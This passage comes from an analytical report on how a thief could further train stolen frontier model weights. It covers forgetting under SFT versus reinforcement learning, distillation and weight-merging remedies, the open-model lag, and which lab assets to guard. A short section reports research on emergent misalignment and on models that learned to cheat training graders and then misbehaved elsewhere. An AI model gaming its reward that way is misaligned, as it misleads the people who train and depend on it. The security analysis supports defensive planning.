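Much of the evidence comes from a toy experiment with a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. Researchers trained it further on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit, so many different sets of answers were correct.

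Suppose the original network, shown an even digit, answers 2 with probability 0.6, 4 with probability 0.2 and 3 with probability 0.2. After training, it might answer 2 with probability 0.7425, 4 with 0.2475 and 3 with 0.01. Or it might answer 4 with probability 0.98 and each of the others with 0.01. Both versions correctly give an even digit 99% of the time, but D, the KL divergence from the original network to the trained one, is 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution, because most of the network's successful attempts are 2s. SFT trains the network to match the labels, so if every label is 4, the network ends up far from the original.

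In this toy experiment, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. SFT on labels chosen to minimize the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. In a separate test on the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's successful attempts caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so the penalty for wrong answers does not protect old skills. Training on the model's own output seems to protect them, as Huan and colleagues also concluded about mathematics training.

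The link was weaker in the language models, where the divergence explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the link behaves at frontier scale. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which used the same 3-billion-weight model, also found that divergence did not fully predict forgetting. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's circuits, the groups of internal components that carry out a task, but it learned the new task more slowly.

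SFT does not always do more damage than reinforcement learning. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used examples written by Qwen3-32B to train Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base. Gemma forgot much more broadly, while the Qwen model scored higher on GPQA-Diamond than the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the closer match between the Qwen student and its Qwen teacher. But only Gemma was a finished model, so it also had more post-training to lose.

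### Company documents and the original model as teacher

Reinforcement learning improves behaviour but adds little new knowledge. A thief who wants a model to know the contents of a private archive has to train it on the documents. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a test of this kind. The company trained Qwen3-8B, a finished model, on its own internal documents, then tested it with questions about them and with IFEval:

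| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 version after distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone more than doubled the model's score on the company's questions but cut its instruction-following score by nearly half. Thinking Machines then mixed in chat examples, which it made by having the original Qwen3-8B answer requests from a public collection. This prevented most of the loss, but no proportion of chat examples kept the instruction-following score at its original 85%. A LoRA adapter learned less from the documents and still lost some of the model's ability to follow instructions.

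The repair used the original model as a teacher. The trained model wrote answers to ordinary chat requests, and the original Qwen3-8B gave its own probability for each token of those answers. The advantage of a token was

A = ln p(original) − ln p(trained).

If the trained model gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gave it 0.05, the advantage is ln(0.05/0.5) ≈ −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the original gave it 0.8, the advantage is about +0.47, and training makes the token more likely. The method needs far less compute than ordinary reinforcement learning because the model gets feedback on every token instead of one score per attempt. The model also learns to recover from its own mistakes because it trains on answers it wrote itself, which it cannot do by copying someone else's text.

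Distillation brought the IFEval score back to 83%, and the document score rose from 36% to 41%. This is one experiment on a small model, with only one test of its earlier skills. Training on the documents could also have damaged the model's programming or mathematics, and the published scores would not show whether distillation restored those skills.

### Does SFT or reinforcement learning do more harm to reasoning models?

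Several studies from 2026 further trained finished models that could already reason at length. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that SFT damaged the skill it was training. The researchers had OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B solve 80,000 programming problems, then trained Qwen3-8B on the solutions. Qwen's score fell from 49.6% to 36.6% on LiveCodeBench v6 and from 18.8% to 8.7% on OJBench, another collection of contest problems.

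Huang and colleagues blame differences in style, because the training made Qwen3-8B imitate GPT-OSS's connecting phrases as well as its solutions. To test this, they had the two models write each training example together. GPT-OSS wrote the parts that carried the solution, Qwen wrote phrases such as "Okay, let's see", and two tiny models determined where to switch. Training on these examples raised Qwen's scores to 55.4% on LiveCodeBench and 25.4% on OJBench, even though GPT-OSS had written up to 78% of the tokens.

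Response length may also have contributed. GPT-OSS often needs more than the 40,000 tokens that the tests allowed, so a student model that learned to write at similar length could have hit the limit before finishing. On OJBench, GPT-OSS scored 11 points below the jointly written solutions with a 40,000-token limit, but slightly above them with a 64,000-token limit. Whether or not length contributed, the result is a reason for caution with public datasets, since many contain reasoning written by another model.

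Examples with no reasoning at all cause a different failure. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, trained four small reasoning models on chemistry answers that came with short explanations but no separate reasoning. On new chemistry questions, Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning entirely, although its accuracy had gone up. On GSM8K it now reasoned properly in only 60% of its answers. It got 98% of those right and 80% of all answers right, so its accuracy on the rest was about

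(80 − 0.60 × 98) / 0.40 ≈ 53%.

The model could still reason well but often did not start reasoning. Anyone who checked only its chemistry scores would have thought the training had succeeded. In three of the four models, much of the damage was prevented by a small change, which was to leave the empty reasoning section out of the loss.

*TÜDÜM* (Bingöl and Türkoğlu, 2026) describes how a two-person university team trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, to reason in Turkish, because it tended to switch to English on hard problems. SFT on about 16,000 examples, with a LoRA adapter on four H200s, largely achieved this. But the model's average on six tests fell from 81.7% to 75.8%, and its IFEval score fell from 88.6% to 72.9%. Some of the loss in mathematics may come from shorter reasoning, because the average answer on AIME 2024 shrank from 7,163 words to 4,202.

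Reinforcement learning on Turkish mathematics problems then raised the average to 78.1%, but it evidently repaired little besides mathematics. The AIME 2024 score reached 86.7%, above the original model's 82.2%, while IFEval recovered only 2 of the nearly 16 points it had lost. The 78.1% average is slightly inflated because Bingöl and Türkoğlu used these same six tests to pick the best of six saved copies of the model.

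Reinforcement learning applied directly to finished models has a much better record. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, trained models on 13,000 requests for writing, advice and answers that follow set instructions. A language model graded each answer against a rubric and also gave it an overall mark, while small programs checked exact demands such as length. With all three scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward was

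R = (rubric + checks + α × overall) / (2 + α),

where α sets the weight of the overall mark. No mathematics or science problems were in the mix, so one might have expected those skills to fade. They did not:

| Model | Further training | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SFT on programming solutions from GPT-OSS | 60.2 → 55.8 | – |
| Qwen3.5-27B | SFT on Turkish reasoning | 73.1 → 71.6 | 88.6 → 72.9 |
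| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on open-ended requests | 62.8 → 62.1 | 85.4 → 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Reinforcement learning on open-ended requests | 51.6 → 58.7 | 83.5 → 89.8 |

Both models also improved slightly on AIME 2024 and GSM8K. The 0.7-point fall for Qwen3-30B-A3B is between one and two of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, well within chance. The 7-point rise for GLM-4.7-Flash is harder to explain, because nothing in the training taught science. The model already solved 90% of AIME 2024, so it may have been losing marks on GPQA through badly formatted or unfinished answers, which training in following instructions could have fixed.

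A model's average score can stay steady even when it starts getting particular questions wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts the questions that a model got right before training and wrong afterwards. Weng and colleagues report only averages, so their results can't rule out the loss of particular facts, though they do rule out broad damage to reasoning.

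The evidence still points clearly to SFT being more damaging than reinforcement learning, at least when the examples come from another model. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 caused negligible losses on IFEval. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) reports that forgetting is worst when SFT follows reinforcement learning, and anyone who applies SFT to a finished reasoning model has to use that order. The studies of reasoning models used different tasks for the two methods, so the comparison is not controlled, and none of these models had more than about 30 billion weights.

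The 2025 paper suggests that SFT overwrites earlier learning because its updates are much larger. That explanation is doubtful because the size of the weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in *RL's Razor*. A trainer also can't count on later reinforcement learning to repair the damage. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found that too much SFT makes a model overconfident in its choice of tokens and reduces the gains from subsequent reinforcement learning.

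### Changes in conduct

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior without changing its test scores. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes the best-known case. After being fine-tuned to write code with security flaws without warning the user, some models gave malicious advice in conversations unrelated to code. Coding tests would not reveal this change, which makes the model less reliable for whoever trained it.

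Reinforcement learning carries a similar risk when the grader is faulty. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also began to misbehave in other situations. A thief who builds graders hastily could therefore end up with an agent that misleads its new owner about other things as well as test results.

It is hard to predict how far a habit learned in fine-tuning will spread. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained Qwen3-4B to box its final answers to mathematics problems. It then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When each training example also stated the rule, this rose to 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence in the same place, stating only that the question came from a larger set, also raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers could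 not explain why.

Further fine-tuning may also weaken good behaviour that a developer has trained into a model. The same researchers took two versions of Qwen3-32B that another group had trained to show less self-interested misbehaviour in simulated agent tasks. After further training on harmless, unrelated examples, one version had lost 88% of the improvement at its worst point, and the other had lost 39% at its worst point. Each figure comes from a single run. According to earlier research that Twist and colleagues cite, fine-tuning can also unintentionally weaken a model's refusals.

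### Remedies without the original training data

The usual way to preserve a model's existing skills during fine-tuning is to mix some of its old training data with the new examples. A thief does not have that data, but the stolen model can generate a substitute by answering ordinary requests. Thinking Machines found that Qwen3-8B kept its chat skills better when its own answers were mixed in than when the larger Qwen3-32B's were.

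de la Fuente and Conmy found the same when they trained Qwen3-32B on answers written by Claude, which had lowered its GPQA score. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to unrelated requests restored most of the loss, while Claude's answers to the same requests did not help. The timing mattered as well. When they added Qwen's answers only after the main training, the GPQA score recovered but the newly trained behaviour faded.

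This substitute slows forgetting but does not stop it. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B only on its own answers, and the model's IFEval score still fell at every practical learning rate. Each batch of answers differs a little from the model's average behaviour, and the company suspects that these small differences add up.

Smaller updates are open to anyone, for instance through a lower learning rate, fewer passes through the data or a LoRA adapter. They are weak protection on their own, since the damage to Qwen3.5-27B and to the four models that stopped reasoning all came from training with adapters. *RL's Razor* suggests limiting the change in the model's answers instead of the change in its weights. In reinforcement learning, a trainer can do this by subtracting a penalty for divergence from the reward:

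R′ = R − β × D,

where β sets the strength of the penalty and D is some measure of divergence from the original model. The trainer needs only the original model to calculate it. A large β preserves more of the old behaviour but leaves less room to learn the new task.

Distillation from the original suits a thief well because it needs only the stolen model and a collection of ordinary requests. Keeping two copies of a trillion-weight model in memory would be expensive, but a thief who has trained an adapter needs only one, because switching the adapter off restores the original model for use as the teacher. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Z.ai dealt with forgetting between the reinforcement learning stages of the much larger GLM-5, so it is a practical concern for developers of large models too. If the requests overlap with the new task, distillation will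 also train the model to return to its old answers on that task.

Another remedy needs no further training. A trainer can move the weights only part of the way from the original model W₀ to the fine-tuned model W₁:

W = W₀ + λ(W₁ − W₀).

Scaling the fine-tuning change by λ leaves the model unchanged at λ = 0 and applies the full change at λ = 1. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Exploring self-distilled reasoning for supervised fine-tuning with Amazon Nova* recommends this scaling to recover reasoning after SFT on examples that contain none. In a test with reasoning examples, an Amazon Nova model scored 12.3% on the new task before training and 65.2% with the full change. It scored 66.7% at λ = 0.7, so removing almost a third of the change did not lower the score, but it scored only 34.4% at λ = 0.3.

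The same arithmetic can combine several specialists that started from one model:

W = W₀ + λ₁(W₁ − W₀) + λ₂(W₂ − W₀).

If training on code raised a weight by 0.10 and training on law lowered it by 0.10, the changes cancel when λ₁ and λ₂ are equal, and the merged model may lose some of its skill in both subjects. Training on every subject in one run can cause similar conflicts, and VESSL AI warns of this for mathematics and code. Merging at least lets a small team train on one subject at a time and try many values of λ with little compute and none of the developer's data.

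A thief who needs only a few separate skills can avoid merging by keeping one adapter for each. Mind Lab used separate adapters in this way for Macaron-V1. The original weights stay intact, and any damage disappears when the software switches the adapter off. While an adapter is active, though, it can still damage general skills that a specialist model needs. A coding agent that has stopped following instructions or reasoning before it answers is of little use, even if it has learned a lot about one company's code.

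## How far results on open models apply to a stolen frontier model

The public cases show what outsiders can add to weights that anyone can download. A stolen frontier model would differ from those models in several ways, most of which would make further training slower or more expensive. The main exception is that it would be stronger, so it could learn from tasks that weaker models never solve.

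### Documentation and help from the developer

An open release usually comes with a technical description and working code, and the developer of a large model often helps other companies support it too. Kimi K3 is an example of why that help matters. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.5, resembled models that the free program SGLang could already run, so most of SGLang's code worked without changes. Kimi K3's design was different. According to LMSYS, 69 of its 93 attention layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text and overwrite it at every token, while the other 24 store data about each earlier token in the usual way. SGLang had to manage memory for both kinds. The experts also used a new activation function, the nonlinear step between two matrices, and none of the existing fast code for MoE models worked with them.

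Moonshot and Nvidia worked with the engineers who prepared SGLang for the launch. Once the model ran, improvements raised its speed in a single conversation from about 45 tokens per second to 113. About 10 of the extra 68 tokens per second came from code that Nvidia supplied or helped to write. A thief could use slower software, but rollouts take most of the GPU time in reinforcement learning, so every training run would cost more.

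A thief with no documentation would have to work out the architecture from the weights, which RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) says might be possible. The names and sizes of the tensors would probably reveal that a model like Kimi K3 has two kinds of attention layer. But an activation function usually has no weights of its own, so the file might not show which one the model uses, and the thief would have to try candidates until the model worked properly. RAND also considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is much less information and many more employees need to know it. A group that can steal the weights may therefore also have the architecture.

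None of the 16 notable open releases listed in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. Results on open models therefore already reflect the difficulty of working without the developer's training data. They don't reflect the work of getting an undocumented model to run and train correctly, but the thief has to do most of that work only once. Afterwards, the model should respond to training much as a documented one would.

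### What a finished model can still learn

A leading company has already trained its model on most of the work customers pay for, so the model will learn very little from common exercises but may learn a lot from harder ones. Suppose a weaker open model solves a difficult task once in 1,000 attempts and a stolen frontier model solves it once in ten. With eight attempts per group, only 0.8% of the weaker model's groups contain both a success and a failure, compared with 57% of the stronger model's.

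An easy task is more useful for training the weaker model than the frontier model. If the weaker model succeeds half the time and the frontier model succeeds 99% of the time, 99% of the weaker model's groups are useful for training, compared with only 7.7% of the frontier model's. The same training method would suit both models, but they would need almost entirely different tasks. The thief would need harder tasks, which cost more to build and check.

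Composer 2 is the closest public case, because Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 even though Moonshot had already trained it as a programming agent. But Kimi K2.5 was not a frontier model. It scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released nine days later, scores 155.3. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. Anthropic had probably already taught Opus 4.6 some of what Cursor taught Kimi, so a stolen model of that standard would probably gain less from the same training. This argument is weaker for work the developer never trained the model to do, such as changes to a private codebase.

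### Size, chips and secrecy

Companies do not publish the sizes of their best closed models, but *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that Composer 2, with 1.04 trillion weights, is probably smaller than proprietary models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5. The GPT-5 figure is speculative, and the extra compute may have gone into more training text instead of more weights. A thief would still need to plan for a model at least as large as the biggest in the public cases, and for the memory it would require.

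Prices give another rough indication of running costs. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a long cybersecurity test using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anthropic's price includes its profit, so the difference in computing cost is smaller than the difference in price. If the frontier model still costs more to run, a thief would pay the extra cost on every rollout.

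Access to chips depends more on the thief than on the model. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the GPUs and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. Private use needs much less hardware. Based on the runs on trillion-weight models, a group that wants one adapter for its own work might need only one or two eight-GPU machines, while full-parameter training takes hundreds of GPUs. A government with large data centres could do both.

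A thief has a strong reason to keep a stolen model private, because the developer might recognise it. The public teams never faced this disadvantage. Banerjee points out that if the thief published the model or sold access to it, the developer could easily recognise it, for example by having trained it in advance to react to a secret phrase. Mistral's chief executive said that the leaked copy of Miqu carried a watermark.

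A thief who uses the model privately loses much of the help that made the public projects work. Fireworks engineers spent months working with Cursor's team, and Cursor learned from its customers which answers were useful. Miqu's users shared converted files and adapters. A thief cannot openly report a bug in software for a model that only its developer is supposed to have. These losses matter most for a broad product like Composer 2, but someone who wants an agent for one company's code can judge the results privately.

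### How quickly open models catch up

A stolen model loses value as free open-weight models improve. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, now scores 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

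The lag depends on the date of measurement. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open model appears. Figures for the day of release therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

Other tests give longer lags. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on its index. Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on questions about photographs of partly assembled furniture.

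The type of test may matter as much as the subject. *How far behind are open models* compares results from 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune models for public tests, and test questions can leak into training data, so private tests are probably the better guide to how a model handles unfamiliar work.

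| Measure | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity tests (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
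| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | – | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models*) | – | 8–10 months |

AISI's results suggest that the gap between open and closed models is wider for long tasks. On 70 short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The overall gap of four to seven months is smaller than the six to ten months that AISI measured for open models released from January to September 2025.

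The current gap is therefore about three or four months on broad indices and six or seven in some specialised areas. If a thief needed two months to get an undocumented model working and two more to train it, an open model might match the original before the new version was ready. An experienced team can move faster, as Cursor did when it released Composer 2 less than two months after Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights. The specialised version may also keep its advantage for longer than the original, because a new open model would lack its special training.

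These lags apply to models the public can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a thief who stole an unreleased model could have a longer lead.

### Four options on one coding test

Someone who wants a strong model can use an open one, adapt an open one, use a stolen one or adapt a stolen one. The main results table in *Composer 2 Technical Report* has figures for all of these except adapting a stolen model, if Claude Opus 4.6 stands in for a stolen model. Opus 4.6 is a closed frontier model that Cursor tested alongside its own, and nobody is known to have stolen it.

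| Option | Example | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model as released | Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 or 73.0 | 47.3 or 50.8 |
| Open model, adapted | Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Stolen model as taken | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 or 77.8 | 58.0 or 65.4 |
| Stolen model, adapted | none | unmeasured | unmeasured | unmeasured |

Where the table gives two scores, the second is the developer's own figure.

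Adapting Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2 added 25.3 points on CursorBench, while switching to Opus 4.6 would have added 22.2. Good further training of an open model therefore raised the score about as much as switching to a frontier model would have. The 3.1-point difference between Composer 2 and Opus 4.6 is too small to rank them. Opus 4.6 did better on SWE-bench Multilingual, and on Terminal-Bench the order depends on which of its scores one uses. The comparison also depends on which frontier model is used, since GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on CursorBench, above Composer 2.

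CursorBench also favours Composer 2, because Cursor wrote the test and used it to guide the training. The figures measure how well each model does Cursor's kind of work with Cursor's tools, so we can't tell from them how the four options would compare in law, chemistry or even another company's software.

The table may understate how useful theft would be to a small team. Training Composer 2 almost certainly cost millions of dollars. A team with $100,000 could not repeat that training and would end up with a model that performs somewhere between Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2, though nobody has measured where. Opus 4.6, by contrast, scored 58.2 with no further training.

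On the other hand, people can get better open models for free by waiting. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, 12 weeks after K2.5, and it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. That closed almost half of the gap between K2.5 and Opus 4.6, although the uncertainty in each score is larger than the improvement.

The fourth option needs an estimate. Kimi K2.5 fell 64.0 points short of a perfect score on CursorBench, and Cursor's training recovered 25.3 of them, or about 40%. If equally good training recovered the same share for Opus 4.6, its score would be

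58.2 + 0.395 × (100 − 58.2) ≈ 74.7.

That is probably optimistic. Part of Kimi's improvement came from learning to use Cursor's tools, and Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Multilingual fell much less than Kimi's when the models ran with those tools. A modest team would also have far fewer tasks and GPUs than Cursor, and careless fine-tuning could push the score below 58.2. The gain could still be large on a narrow job that neither developer had trained its model to do.

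### Which assets are most worth guarding

*Securing AI Model Weights* bases its argument on the difference in cost between training a frontier model and running a stolen one. To reproduce the weights, a rival needs the compute, data and algorithms used to train the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough compute to run the model, and RAND put the cost of running it at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens.

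On this view, a company should protect its weights first. They are also easier to protect than most other assets, because the company can keep them on a few servers and let staff use the model without being able to copy it. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model no longer has any value once the developer has published it.

Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, has also addressed the objection that newer models soon overtake a stolen one. Nevo accepts that this matters in competition between countries, although a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. In Nevo's view, it matters less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after its developer releases a better one. That is true, but the relevant comparison is with free models, because a theft adds little to the danger once a free model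 can help someone do the same harm. AISI describes the months before that point as time for defenders to prepare, which is a reason to guard a dangerous new model's weights most heavily in its first months.

Banerjee is more sceptical about how much a thief learns from weights, and argues that they reveal the architecture and little else about how the developer built the model. The argument comes from a short post that Banerjee calls hastily written. One possible exception is a model trained on the company's internal documents, since a thief might learn trade secrets by asking it. A reader replied that current models probably were not trained on such documents.

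Banerjee also doubts that stolen weights would sell for much while open models are only a few months behind. The most valuable target would be an unreleased model that greatly speeds up AI research, because the thief could use it to develop better models. A company would then need to give priority to protecting its newest internal models and the research knowledge that the weights do not reveal.

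RAND has since covered that knowledge in a second report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which Nevo co-wrote. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that weights give a thief a capability they can use immediately, while a good training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For example, someone who learned how to train models from human feedback before researchers published the method would not have had a finished model, but could have made each new one much more useful.

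Such knowledge is useful only to someone with the compute, data and staff to apply it. Post-training methods need less of all three than pretraining does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a small team could use these methods to improve a public model, so a leaked training recipe could be useful to people who never steal any weights. They recommend dividing the knowledge so that few employees hold all of it. This is harder than securing a file because people also remember the knowledge and talk about it.

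Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. If so, a thief who wants help with ordinary programming gains little from stolen weights that a free download wouldn't provide, and old weights need less protection than new ones. The argument is weaker for long or unfamiliar tasks, where the measured gaps between open and frontier models are wider.

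Composer 2 suggests that post-training data and tools also need protection. Cursor reached roughly the level of Opus 4.6 with open weights, but it also had realistic coding tasks, working verifiers and records of what its users wanted. A rival who stole a similar collection could use it on any strong open model, and on each better one that followed. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage likewise lists code, customer data and algorithmic insights among the things a company must protect besides its weights. Brundage also mentions distillation, which better protection for the weights doesn't prevent. Restricting a model's outputs makes the product less useful to honest customers.
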